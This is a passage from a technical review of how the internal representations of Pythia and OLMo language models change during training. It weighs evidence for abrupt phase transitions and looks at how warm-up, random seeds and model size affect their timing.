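In Pythia-1.4B, all five measures stayed near their starting values until step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), then rose. Kim and Lim describe the last Pythia checkpoint as the final release, but it is probably step 64,000, the latest step they list.

There is no measurement for an untrained OLMo-1B, but Pythia-1B has the same number of layers and width. After 4 billion tokens, OLMo-1B's values are close to those of the untrained Pythia-1B, which suggests that OLMo-1B's layers had barely begun to depend on one another. Pythia-1.4B's layers had probably already begun to do so by that point. The comparison between OLMo-1B and Pythia-1B is rough because the two families arrange their blocks differently.

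The joint computation matters to the finished models. When Kim and Lim removed the part that needed three particular layers, Pythia-1.4B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose 52-fold, compared with threefold when they removed a random vector of the same length. In OLMo-1B, the difference was much smaller for three layers (2.5-fold against 1.9-fold) but large for two (218-fold against 19-fold).

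In all seven models that Kim and Lim examined, pairs of layers with more similar vectors tended to depend on each other less. This fits the fall in similarity between Pythia's layers, but it doesn't show that predictions settle later. A late layer could depend strongly on earlier ones and still only make the model more confident in the word it already ranked first.

### Earlier, later, or later but more accurate?

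As Pythia trains, its predictions become more accurate and seem most likely to settle in later layers. Pythia-12B's accuracy nearly quadrupled between about step 500 and the end of training. The shift to later layers is only an inference from the similarity between layers, their growing dependence on one another and the delay for rare words. It may hold for the average prediction but not for a particular common word, which could settle in earlier layers as training goes on.

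The dependence between layers grew in the first-generation 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, while the similarity between layers hardly changed in OLMo 2. Neither result shows at which layer the top word becomes fixed. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) comes closest to measuring this directly. It applied the logit lens to every layer at each studied checkpoint of OLMo-2 and OLMo-0724, and counted how many benchmark questions each layer's top word answered correctly, to choose layers for closer study. Those counts could show when intermediate layers become accurate, but not how often their top words match the last layer's.

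The full test looks like it would take little compute. Belrose and colleagues trained each tuned lens on about 66 million tokens. Training one for each of ten Pythia-1.4B checkpoints would take about 660 million tokens, or 0.2% of the model's training tokens. Using checkpoints from step 2,000 onwards would avoid most of the trouble with the changing output matrix, and adding a few earlier ones would show how strong the false agreement is.

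A test would record each layer's accuracy and the convergence layer at every checkpoint, separately for common and rare words. It would also track a fixed set of words that the model predicts correctly at every checkpoint. If the convergence layer rose for those words too, the model would be using more of its depth for the same predictions. If it rose only in the overall average, the cause would be the growing share of harder words.

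## Are the changes gradual or abrupt?

The best candidate for an abrupt change occurs in Pythia-1.4B between steps 256 and 512, when its deep layers begin to process text much as those of finished models do. Pythia has no checkpoint between those steps, so the change could have taken anywhere from one step to 256. Most other changes with known dates took longer in proportion to the step at which they began, and some apparent jumps come from the choice of time axis or threshold.

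### What "abrupt" can mean

In the simplest sense, a change is abrupt if it takes little time. Whether 256 steps is a short time depends on what it is compared with. It is 0.2% of Pythia's training, but a change that starts at step 256 and lasts 256 steps takes as long as all the training before it.

"Abrupt" can also mean discontinuous, so that a quantity jumps from one value to another. A quantity like the residual norm can't literally do this, because it varies continuously with the weights and each training step changes the weights only slightly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) summarises how physicists distinguish two kinds of phase transition. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, a quantity that describes the system's state (the *order parameter*) jumps when a control parameter such as temperature crosses a critical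 value. In a continuous transition, the order parameter grows smoothly from zero, so a phase transition need not involve a jump.

A system can also start to behave differently without any quantity jumping. For example, when a surface slowly changes from a dome into a bowl, its curvature passes smoothly through zero, but a ball that used to roll away from the centre now rolls back to it.

### The same curve on two time axes

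A simple curve that rises from 0 to 1 shows how much the axis matters:

f(t) = t^n / (t^n + τ^n)

Here t is the training step, τ is the step at which the curve reaches one half, and n sets its steepness. The curve reaches 10% when (t/τ)^n = 1/9 and 90% when (t/τ)^n = 9, so

t_90 / t_10 = 81^(1/n)

Going from 10% to 90% takes an 81-fold increase in the step number with n = 1 and a ninefold increase with n = 2. For the change to fit between steps 256 and 512, this increase, 81^(1/n), must be at most 2, so n must be at least ln 81 / ln 2, or about 6.3.

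The table shows how wide the rise from 10% to 90% would look on a plot of Pythia's whole training. The logarithmic axis starts at step 1.

| n | Rise from 10% to 90% | Share of a linear axis | Share of a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | steps 40 to 3,260 | 2% | 37% |
| 2 | steps 121 to 1,090 | 0.7% | 19% |
| 6.3 | steps 256 to 512 | 0.2% | 6% |
| 6.3 | steps 70,000 to 140,000 | 49% | 6% |

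The n = 1 curve looks abrupt on a linear axis and gradual on a logarithmic one, while the late change in the last row looks gradual on the linear axis and abrupt on the logarithmic one. Hong and Hong argue that a transition is more convincing if it shows up in raw training steps, without a logarithmic axis. For early changes, looking abrupt on a linear axis is poor evidence of a transition, because that axis compresses the first few thousand steps so much that any change within them looks nearly vertical.

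The gaps between checkpoints also limit how well we can tell gradual changes from abrupt ones. If the curve is centred in the gap between steps 256 and 512, n = 6.3 gives values of 10% and 90% at the two ends, n = 20 gives 0.1% and 99.9%, and a switch within a single step gives 0% and 100%. With ordinary measurement error, n = 20 looks the same as the single-step switch. If a study uses only every thousandth step, even a change spread across steps 0 to 1,000 looks like one jump.

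### Thresholds can create jumps

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a minimal example in which a score rises smoothly as z = a log s + b, where s is the model's scale, but a benchmark records only whether z exceeds a threshold. The recorded result therefore jumps from 0 to 1 when z crosses the threshold. The same happens if s is the training step.

Counting the share of cases above a threshold makes the jump less sharp but doesn't remove it. Suppose a quantity grows by 34% with every doubling of the step number, and individual cases scatter around its typical value with a standard deviation of about 12%. The share of cases above a fixed threshold goes from 10% to 90% within a single doubling, even though the quantity keeps growing at the same relative rate.

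The number of values above a cut-off can jump because the cut-off moves, even when the values hardly change. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, tested how well recent weight updates predict the next ones. They counted the groups of weights that were more predictable than a cut-off, which they recomputed at each checkpoint from shuffled groups. In the attention heads of Pythia-70M, the average share of predictable groups fell from 30 percentage points above chance to 3 below it between steps 19,000 and 20,000. That drop was 3.7 times as large as the next largest change. The cut-off shifted a lot between those steps, while the median score of the real groups hardly changed.

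Thresholds don't explain every sharp change. Studies of models' abilities usually check whether a threshold is responsible by replacing accuracy, which counts each answer as right or wrong, with a continuous score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) did this for two sets of exam questions, using the probability of the correct answer and the squared prediction error. Both measures still began to improve only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes sharp transitions across model sizes and data mixtures that also appear in the validation loss.

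Researchers also use "phase transition" for changes that are quite slow. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies it to Pythia-1B between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, a 31-fold increase in training, during which the model's accuracy on a grammar test rose from about 50% to over 90%. Biderman and colleagues report a "phase change" after step 65,000, when Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters begin to do better on arithmetic with common numbers than with rare ones. Yet when the 12-billion-parameter model was given four worked examples of multiplication, the gap was 13, 29, 47, 58, 72 and 76 points at six evenly spaced checkpoints starting at step 13,000.

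### Two coordinates for each layer

Song and colleagues make the most detailed case for a transition in the residual stream. They ran 96 long documents (books, scientific papers and government reports) through each model and summarized each document's vectors at each layer with two numbers.

Let δ be the difference between the document's average vector and the average over all tokens in the other 95 documents. Let C be the covariance matrix of the token vectors within the document, and let tr stand for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The coordinates are

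u = |δ|² / √(tr C²)

d_C = (tr C)² / tr C²

The *document distinguishability*, u, is high when a document's vectors are far from those of other documents relative to their own spread. The *document dimension*, d_C, is the participation ratio within one document. If a document's vectors vary in 100 directions, with a variance of 1 in each, then d_C is 100 and √(tr C²) is 10. An offset with |δ|² = 10 then gives a u of 1.

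As a document passes through the layers, it traces a path on a chart of u against d_C. Song and colleagues first compared eight finished models from five families, not including Pythia, with 156 untrained runs, in which they replaced the weights inside those models' blocks with random numbers. Paths in the finished models entered a small central region within the first few layers and stayed there. Most paths in the untrained runs drifted outwards. With small random weights, they usually drifted towards high u and low d_C, where all the tokens of a document become alike. With large random weights, they drifted towards low u and high d_C, and the documents became hard to tell apart.

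### An equation of motion over depth

Some untrained paths cross the central region on their way elsewhere, so a path's position doesn't reveal whether it will stay. To find out, Song and colleagues modelled how the paths move. Let x_l be a document's position after layer *l*, with both coordinates in base-10 logarithms, and let v_l = x_l − x_(l−1) be the movement that layer produces. They fitted a discrete Langevin equation, the kind physicists use for a particle that feels both a force and random kicks:

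v_(l+1) = α v_l + F(x_l) + η_l

F is the average push at a given position, and η is the remaining fluctuation. The *inertia coefficient* α is the fraction of one layer's movement that carries over into the next. With α = 0.5, a layer that moves a document by 0.10 adds 0.05 to the next layer's movement in the same direction. With α = 0, the expected movement depends only on the current position.

They then asked whether neighbouring paths approach each other. Close to a reference point P, the force is roughly linear:

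F(x) ≈ a + J(x − P)

The matrix J and α determine the factor ρ by which a small gap between paths grows or shrinks at each layer. The *contraction rate* is −ln ρ, which is positive when paths converge. If α is zero and J shrinks gaps by 2% in the slowest direction, ρ is 0.98 and the contraction rate is 0.02.

In the untrained runs, α was 0.29 and the contraction rate was −0.022. The force pushed paths together in one direction and apart in another, a pattern called a saddle. In the finished models, α was about zero and the contraction rate was 0.011. The force pulled paths inwards from every direction, which makes the centre a stable node, but the pull was so weak that a gap between paths would still be 77% of its original size after 24 layers.

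### Pythia-1.4B between steps 256 and 512

The team then repeated the measurements at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, using the first 2,048 tokens of each document. They defined the deep layers as the second half of the network, excluding the final block. This gave 12 layers and 1,152 document states per checkpoint.

| Measurement | Step 0 | Steps 64 to 256 | Step 512 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deep-layer states in the region of finished models | 89% | almost zero at step 256 | the vast majority |
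| Inertia coefficient | near the level at steps 64 to 256 | about 0.54 | about −0.04 |
| Contraction rate | about 0 | about 0 | mostly positive |

(The last two values of the inertia coefficient are fitted levels for each period.)

The share and the inertia coefficient both jumped between steps 256 and 512. The contraction rate became positive without a jump. The timing of this change is the least precise of the three, because estimating the rate required pooling checkpoints. Grouping the checkpoints differently gave the same overall pattern.

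At step 0, the untrained model seems to be in the same region as finished models, but its paths are only passing through. In the deep layers, the average cosine similarity between one movement and the next was 0.99, so the typical document's path was still nearly straight. With more layers, it would presumably have left the region. Song and colleagues therefore group step 0 with the untrained runs.

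Massive activations can't explain the jump directly, because the team excluded the first 16 tokens, the last token and any token whose vector was more than eight times as long as the document's median. Massive activations also seem to appear later than the jump, at around step 1,000, in two other Pythia sizes. Last-layer outlier dimensions are an unlikely cause, since they become numerous only after step 2,000 in Pythia-12B and the team left out the final block.

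### Is it a phase transition?

Song and colleagues interpret the change as a phase transition. If the share rose from below 10% to above 90%, n must be at least 6.3, which is steep even on a logarithmic axis. The change in the inertia coefficient makes a pure threshold effect less likely, because the team fitted it over the whole chart without using the region's boundary. But both measurements come from the same paths in one training run, so they aren't independent evidence.

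The share alone is weaker evidence, because a steady recovery could make it rise suddenly if most states crossed the boundary together. The document dimension fell sharply at the start of training and then recovered, so the model was returning to the region after an early collapse. The boundary also comes from other models. In the finished Pythia-1.4B, the typical deep-layer state has a u of 0.63 and a d_C of 27, compared with 1.08 and 117 in the eight finished models. That distance is about eight times the spread among those eight, although the shorter texts may account for part of it.

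The model also kept changing after it entered the region. Across the checkpoints from step 6,000 onwards, the median d_C was 79, almost three times its final value. The late fall in d_C resembles the compression that Li and colleagues found in effective rank.

As further support, the team used the *lever rule*, which physicists apply when two phases coexist. It predicts that the inertia coefficient is an average of its values in the two phases, weighted by the share φ of states in the region:

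α = φ α_W + (1 − φ) α_D

The fitted levels are α_W = −0.035 inside the region and α_D = 0.538 outside it. The rule reproduces the drop, but this is a weak test. The share φ goes from almost 0 to almost 1 with no checkpoint in between, so any quantity with one level before the gap and another after it would fit about as well. A checkpoint with φ = 0.5 would test the rule properly, because α should then be about 0.25.

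Producing such a checkpoint would take little compute. Biderman and colleagues report that training Pythia-1.4B took 7,120 GPU-hours, so its first 512 steps would take about 25. Saving the weights every 16 steps between steps 256 and 512 would give 15 new checkpoints. If the share and α changed steadily across all of them, the transition would be fast but continuous. If both changed within one 16-step interval, the case for a jump would be much stronger.

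Other random seeds are also necessary. Van der Wal and colleagues reran the smaller models and saved checkpoints at the same early steps. These reruns could show whether the change always falls in the same gap between checkpoints, but not what happens within that gap.

### Slower changes elsewhere in Pythia

Few other measurements change as steeply. The table lists the approximate period of each change and the factor by which the step number grew during it. The periods are only roughly comparable, because most of the studies didn't define them as a rise from 10% to 90%.

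| Change | Model | Steps | Growth in step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-layer states enter the region of finished models | 1.4B | between 256 and 512 | at most 2 |
| Number of last-layer outlier dimensions rises from 10% to 90% of its peak | 12B | from 1,000–2,000 to 3,000–4,000 | 1.5 to 4 |
| Output matrix reorganises | 160M, 1B, 6.9B | 512 to 1,600 | about 3 |
| Linguistic information becomes easier to read from the vectors | 14M to 410M | 1,000 to 10,000 | about 10 |

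The outlier dimensions may appear almost as abruptly as the change in Pythia-1.4B, but their number also depends on a threshold. The last row comes from van der Wal and colleagues, who trained classifiers to recover features such as parts of speech and named entities from the vectors. The classifiers' performance began to improve around step 1,000 and rose until about step 10,000, with similar timing across model sizes and seeds. This tenfold increase in steps corresponds to an n of about 1.9.

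The five-parameter law for massive activations describes only what happens after their onset. Its smoothness seems to suggest gradual change, but it doesn't show whether the onset itself is gradual or abrupt. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues write that massive activations appear abruptly, but also that more frequent checkpoints might reveal a more gradual onset.

Another method, which needs no threshold, is to measure how much a model changes from one checkpoint to the next. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) did this for Pythia's predictions at intervals of 1,000 steps. The change was largest near the start and peaked again around step 80,000, possibly because the weights in layer 4 were changing rapidly then. So there may be fast changes late in training too. The early peak can only be dated to roughly the first interval, which includes all of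 steps 256 to 512.

### Could learning-rate warm-up set the timing?

The change in Pythia-1.4B, like the early collapse in effective rank, happens during learning-rate warm-up, which lasts 1,430 steps according to Wang and colleagues. If the learning rate rises linearly, it reaches 18% of its peak by step 256 and 36% by step 512. The end of warm-up therefore can't have triggered the change, but the rising learning rate could still affect when the change happens and how abrupt it looks.

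With the Adam optimiser, the length of an update is roughly proportional to the learning rate. One can therefore measure training by the sum of the learning rates so far. In units of the peak rate, during a warm-up of W steps, this is approximately

S(t) = t² / (2W)

By step 256, the model has had the equivalent of about 23 steps at the full learning rate, and by step 512 about 92. The updates between those checkpoints have three times the total length of all earlier updates. Because this equivalent number of steps, S, quadruples while the actual step number doubles, a curve with an n of only 3.2 when plotted against S would have an n of about 6.3 when plotted against steps. Warm-up could therefore make any change in this period look twice as steep on a logarithmic axis.

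Gu and colleagues trained a small model with only 100 steps of warm-up, and attention sinks appeared after step 1,000, so their appearance didn't depend on warm-up ending at about the same time. A lower learning rate delayed the sinks, so their timing didn't depend only on the number of tokens seen.

One could distinguish between the explanations for Pythia-1.4B by training it with different warm-up lengths while keeping the seed, data order and peak learning rate the same. The table shows when the change should occur under three simple hypotheses.

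| Warm-up length | Tokens seen set the timing | Summed learning rate sets the timing | Current learning rate sets the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 358 steps | 256 to 512 | 128 to 256 | 64 to 128 |
| 1,430 steps (as in Pythia) | 256 to 512 | 256 to 512 | 256 to 512 |
| 5,720 steps | 256 to 512 | 512 to 1,024 | 1,024 to 2,048 |

The answer could lie between these columns, for example if the model needs both enough data and enough change in its weights. Running the first two rows to step 512 and the third to step 2,048 would take about 150 GPU-hours, and repeating them with a few seeds would use less than a tenth of the original training's compute.

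*Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) has already trained Llama-style models with many warm-up lengths, across 33 combinations of model size and peak learning rate. Its batches are a sixteenth the size of Pythia's, so if the change happens after the same number of tokens, it would fall between updates 4,096 and 8,192, well within the study's 128,000-update runs. But the study analyses validation results from after warm-up, and testing the hypotheses would also require weights saved during warm-up.

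## Does the timing shift with model size?

Researchers have dated a few early changes in more than one size of Pythia, and each appears at about the same training step at every size measured. Model size has a clearer effect on how strong a regularity becomes and on how soon layers reach their final form. But researchers could have missed a shift in onset of less than a factor of two, and they have dated several regularities at only one size or not at all.

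### Steps, tokens and tokens per parameter

By step 1,000, every Pythia model has processed 2.1 billion tokens. That is about 30 tokens per parameter for the 70-million-parameter model but only 0.17 for the 12-billion-parameter model. A change that happens at step 1,000 in both models comes about 170 times sooner in the larger one, measured in tokens per parameter. The factor is about 600 if the parameter counts exclude the embedding and output matrices, which hold about 51 million of the smaller model's parameters.

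The right unit for measuring the timing depends on what causes the change. If the change requires a certain amount of text, for example to learn how common each word is, it should happen after the same number of tokens in every model. If each weight needs a certain amount of data, it should happen after the same number of tokens per parameter. If the weights only have to move far enough from their random starting values, it should happen when the learning rates so far add up to the same total. For each case, the table shows when a change that happens at step 1,000 in the 70-million-parameter model should happen in the 12-billion-parameter one.

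| What sets the timing | Unit | Predicted step in Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | tokens | 1,000 |
| Data per weight | tokens per parameter | 171,000, after training has ended |
| Distance the weights have moved | summed learning rate | about 3,600 |

The last row assumes peak learning rates of 0.001 and 0.00012 and a warm-up of 1,430 steps. It probably overstates the delay, because a wider layer adds up more weighted inputs, so smaller changes to each weight can have the same total effect.

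Every Pythia model uses the same batch size, so comparing sizes can't show whether the timing depends on the number of tokens or the number of steps. Warm-up also ends at the same step in every model, so if the timing is the same across sizes, the shared learning-rate schedule could be the cause.

### Which changes have dates at several sizes?

| Change | Source | Pythia sizes | Steps | Tokens per parameter |
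|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank collapses | Billa | 160M, 410M, 2.8B | by 128 | 1.7, 0.65 and 0.10 |
| Deep layers begin to process text as in finished models | Song and colleagues | 1.4B | 256 to 512 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Output matrix reorganises | He and colleagues | 160M, 1B, 6.9B | 512 to 1,600 | 7 to 21 at 160M, 0.16 to 0.49 at 6.9B |
| Massive activations appear | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | 410M, 6.9B | about 1,000 | 5.1 and 0.30 |
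| Intrinsic dimension stops falling | Lee and colleagues | 410M, 1.4B, 6.9B | about 1,000 | 5.1, 1.5 and 0.30 |
| Last-layer outlier dimensions become numerous | Macocco and colleagues | 12B | 2,000 to 4,000 | 0.35 to 0.70 |

In each row with several model sizes, the regularity appears at about the same step, although tokens per parameter differ at least 17-fold. This is good evidence that tokens per parameter do not set the timing. It is weaker evidence against a small effect of size, because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so an onset at step 550 in one model would look the same as an onset at step 950 in another.

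Rows that cover only one model size can't show whether timing shifts with size. Last-layer outlier dimensions seem to appear later than massive activations, but nobody has measured when both appear in the same model, so the delay could be an effect of Pythia-12B's size.

There are no dates at any model size for the growth of the norm over depth or for the convergence layer. The evidence that the largest residual values peak later in a larger model comes from two curves, both from small models. Li and colleagues found the same three phases of effective rank at every size, but gave no dates for them.

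The widest comparison covers models' predictions, not the residual stream. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares the probabilities that models give to words with those from simple counts of word sequences. Early in training, the models' probabilities correlated best with how common each word is, then with how often it follows the previous word, and so on up to five-word sequences. The order was the same in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Later in training, larger models moved further from the statistics of short sequences.

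### How much do random seeds change the timing?

A difference in timing between two model sizes is weak evidence that size matters if two runs of the same size differ by as much. Van der Wal and colleagues made it possible to check this by training 45 new Pythia models, nine at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Including the originals, there are ten runs per size. Each new seed changed both the starting weights and how documents were packed into training sequences.

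Training was largely consistent. For example, classifier scores for linguistic features followed almost the same course at every size, with an average correlation of 0.99. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. Both had spikes in the training loss and sudden drops in accuracy.

The team also looked for phases in statistics of the weights, such as their norm. For each model size, they fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigned every checkpoint to one of five states. The table gives the average step, in thousands, at which runs moved from one state to the next. The ± figures are apparently standard deviations across seeds.

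| Size | State 1 to 2 | State 2 to 3 | State 3 to 4 | State 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M, without the outliers | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

(The paper's text puts the first three moves before step 10,000, which doesn't match these figures.)

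The 160-million-parameter model reaches state 3 about 20,000 steps before the 14-million-parameter model, a gap far larger than the spread between seeds. But the timing doesn't change steadily with size, and the 410-million-parameter runs vary so much that their averages mean little.

It is also unclear whether the states are real phases. The 14-million-parameter model changes state every 33,000 to 36,000 steps, which would be expected if the method were dividing a smooth drift into equal parts. Because the team fitted each model size separately, state 3 in one model may not correspond to state 3 in another.

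Both outliers entered state 3 early, never made the usual move to state 4, and began to deviate long before their accuracy dropped. Relying on one run per size is risky because, with only one run at 410 million parameters, this deviation could have looked like an effect of size.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token predictions diverged between seeds, using five seeds per size from the same suite. Similarity between seeds barely changed until about step 16, rose sharply until about step 256 as the models learned overall word frequencies, then fell until about step 2,000 as they began to use context. After that, the seeds slowly became more alike again.

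These boundaries were about the same at all five sizes, but after step 2,000 larger models became more alike faster, and the smallest hardly did so at all. The difference between sizes may be understated, because the five 410-million-parameter runs included one of the outliers.

Runs with different seeds start to diverge in their predictions at step 256, the last checkpoint before the deep layers of Pythia-1.4B change. This is weak evidence that the change is not specific to that model size, although it was observed in internal vectors rather than predictions.

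Nobody seems to have published when the residual-stream regularities first appear for several seeds. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* compares seeds at three sizes and reports which channels become extreme, but not when the first extreme values appear. Measuring the max-to-median ratio at steps 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000 in all fifty runs could fill this gap without any new training.

### A stronger effect need not start earlier

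The final strength of massive activations depends on model size. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found that the largest max-to-median ratio in finished models rises steeply from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, levels off, and rises again above 6 billion. Gahtan and colleagues found that in finished models, at the layer where the difference is greatest, the first token's vector is 10 times the usual length in Pythia-70M, 18 times in Pythia-160M, 42 times in Pythia-410M and 35 times in Pythia-1B.

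The dip at 1 billion parameters may not be due to size, since that model has fewer layers than the 410-million-parameter model. Wang and colleagues also note that it is the only Pythia model trained in the bfloat16 number format, so they left it out of their comparison of model sizes.

When a fixed threshold defines the onset, models that differ only in the final strength of a regularity can appear to differ in timing. Suppose the ratio at step *t* is the final ratio multiplied by t/(t + 2,000) at every size, so that every model reaches half its final ratio at step 2,000. If the final ratios are 83 and 3,200, as in Pythia-14M and Pythia-12B, the ratio would reach a threshold of 50 at about step 3,000 in the small model and step 32 in the large one.

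Defining onset as the point where the ratio reaches half its final value avoids this problem, but in Pythia's middle layers the ratio is still rising when training stops, so the final value, and therefore the onset, depends on the length of the run. Architecture predicts the level of the ratio much better than its timing.

The output matrix is a real example of the same timing with different strengths. He et al. found that directions in the matrix that peaked by step 128 kept almost all of their strength until step 256 in both Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B. By step 3,000, their strength had dropped to 29% of its peak in Pythia-160M and 63% in Pythia-1B.

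Conversely, models of different widths in *Learnable Multipliers* differed in the middle of training but ended with scores of about the same magnitude.

### The supposed jump near 6.7 billion parameters

The best-known claim about outliers and model size concerns finished models. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) wanted to run language models with 8-bit integers to save memory. Outliers make this difficult because they stretch the range the integers have to cover, so many ordinary values round to zero. The team counted a coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude reached 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at least 6% of token positions.

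Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected positions from 35% to 75%. Many people took this to mean that outliers emerge suddenly at about 6.7 billion parameters.

The original results already gave reasons to doubt the jump between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. Dettmers and colleagues had set their thresholds so that the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, had exactly one outlier, so outliers existed well below 6.7 billion. The 6-billion model was EleutherAI's GPT-J and the 6.7-billion one came from Meta, so they differed in more than size. And the jump became a smooth curve when the outliers were plotted against perplexity.

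Later work has weakened the claim further. Pythia-14M has a smaller spike of the same kind as large models, so a fixed cut-off of 6 may have exaggerated the jump. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, Ahmadian and colleagues found in 2023 that outlier dimensions depend on how a model is trained and are not an inherent result of its size.

If outliers depend on perplexity rather than model size, they should also grow as a single model trains and its predictions improve. They should appear earlier in larger models, which reach a given perplexity sooner. Pythia-12B fits the first prediction only early in training. Between steps 5,000 and 64,000, the number of outlier dimensions in its last layer halves while its accuracy keeps improving. The two studies define outliers differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

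### Larger models settle sooner

Size seems to matter more for when layers finish changing. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, studied five Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they compared what attention and the MLPs add to the residual stream with what they add at the end of training. Their measure was centred kernel alignment:

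CKA(A, B) = |AᵀB|² / (|AᵀA| |BᵀB|)

A and B hold the outputs of one layer at two checkpoints, with one row per token and the average row subtracted from each. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the outputs at the two checkpoints are the same up to rotation and overall scale.

A fifth of the way through training, at about step 28,600, average CKA in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was 0.8 for the MLPs and 0.7 for attention, compared with about 0.5 in the 70- and 160-million models. Early layers settled first at every size, and the larger models settled faster on average because more of their later layers also settled early. At that step, the 2.8-billion model had seen 21 tokens per parameter and the 70-million model had seen 857, so the larger model settled sooner both in steps and in tokens per parameter.

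The team also found that layers tended to settle earlier when their output weights used a larger share of the available directions. For attention weights, this correlation fell from 1.00 in the smallest model to 0.73 in the largest, though the 1.00 is based on only six layers. For MLP weights, it fell from 0.63 to 0.11.

The difference between sizes could have other explanations. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's peak learning rate is less than a sixth of the 70-million-parameter model's, and smaller updates might keep layers closer to their earlier state. The comparison also used only one run per size. CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, so if the sample included first tokens, massive activations could have made large models look more settled than they were.

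*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) used another similarity measure on the 70-, 160- and 410-million-parameter models. Only the first two layers settled before training ended, and they did so in the last third of training. This supports the finding that early layers settle first, but does not test the contrast with larger models.

A layer can also have a high CKA while its vectors are still rotating. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether individual coordinates carry information that a rotation would scramble. They matched each coordinate in one Pythia model to the most similar one in a model with another seed, then repeated this after randomly rotating the vectors. The original coordinates matched better, and their average advantage grew from 0.003 to 0.014 on a correlation scale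 from 0 to 1, mostly after step 30,000. The advantage grew at all five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, but they did not compare the timing across sizes.

### Abilities arrive earlier in larger models, but at random times

Model size has a clearer effect on when abilities appear than on when the early internal changes do. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten seeds at each of the five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model was given a sequence of numbers, followed by the same sequence without its last number, and had to supply the missing number. The researchers dated the ability to the first checkpoint at which the right answer was the most likely next token.

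Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds of the same model size. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned three other tasks earlier, including working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

The ability appeared when several attention heads learned to attend to the right tokens. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint just before the ability appeared, and this recovered most of the improvement. Larger models may learn the ability faster because they have more heads that could learn the right pattern. Adding heads sped up learning in the researchers' small synthetic models.

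Massive activations and the turn in intrinsic dimension may not depend on any one such pattern, which could explain why their timing varies less with size. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the data on abilities come from single prompts in fifty runs, while the dates for the internal changes mostly come from one run per size and a period with few checkpoints. Measuring the internal changes in the same fifty runs could show whether they also have a random element that current studies miss.

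## How much depends on the training recipe?

Attention sinks are the only change that a single study has dated in both families, and they appear much later in OLMo 1B than in Pythia-1B. The families differ in data, architecture, optimiser settings and length of training, so we can't tell from the released models alone which differences cause the delay. Controlled experiments show that extreme coordinates depend so heavily on the optimiser that one team trained a working model with almost none. The experiments also point to an optimiser setting that could explain part of OLMo's delay.

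### Why single coordinates should not stand out

The basic design of a transformer gives no reason for extreme values to sit in particular coordinates. To see why, multiply every residual-stream vector h by the same rotation matrix R. Replace each matrix W_in that reads from the stream with W_in Rᵀ, and each matrix W_out that writes to it with R W_out. Since RᵀR is the identity matrix,

(W_in Rᵀ)(R h) = W_in h

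Every block then does the same computation as before and adds a rotated version of its old output to the rotated stream. Every coordinate changes, but the predictions stay the same.

A strong signal in a random direction would spread over all the coordinates. In a model of width 1,280, such a vector of length 100 would have coordinates with a typical size of 100/√1,280, or about 2.8. Extreme values in a few coordinates therefore need a cause that treats coordinates separately.

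In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for that cause in a 200-million-parameter model. They measured the kurtosis of the coordinates of one token's vector, which is about 3 for a vector in a random direction and higher if a few coordinates dominate. The kurtosis was far above 3 in the trained model and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

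The first suspected cause of the extremes was LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own gain. But a model with a single gain and no mean subtraction had the same extremes, if anything slightly stronger.

Rotating a trained model changed its loss by much less than a new random seed did, which is evidence against another possible cause, rounding error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small signals in separate coordinates, and rotation would mix them.

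The team then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the extremes reappeared in the layers' own coordinates. When each layer had a different rotation, only small extremes formed. Both models learned as well as the original. So the extremes form in the coordinates that the layers' weights use, and they become large only if many layers share those coordinates.

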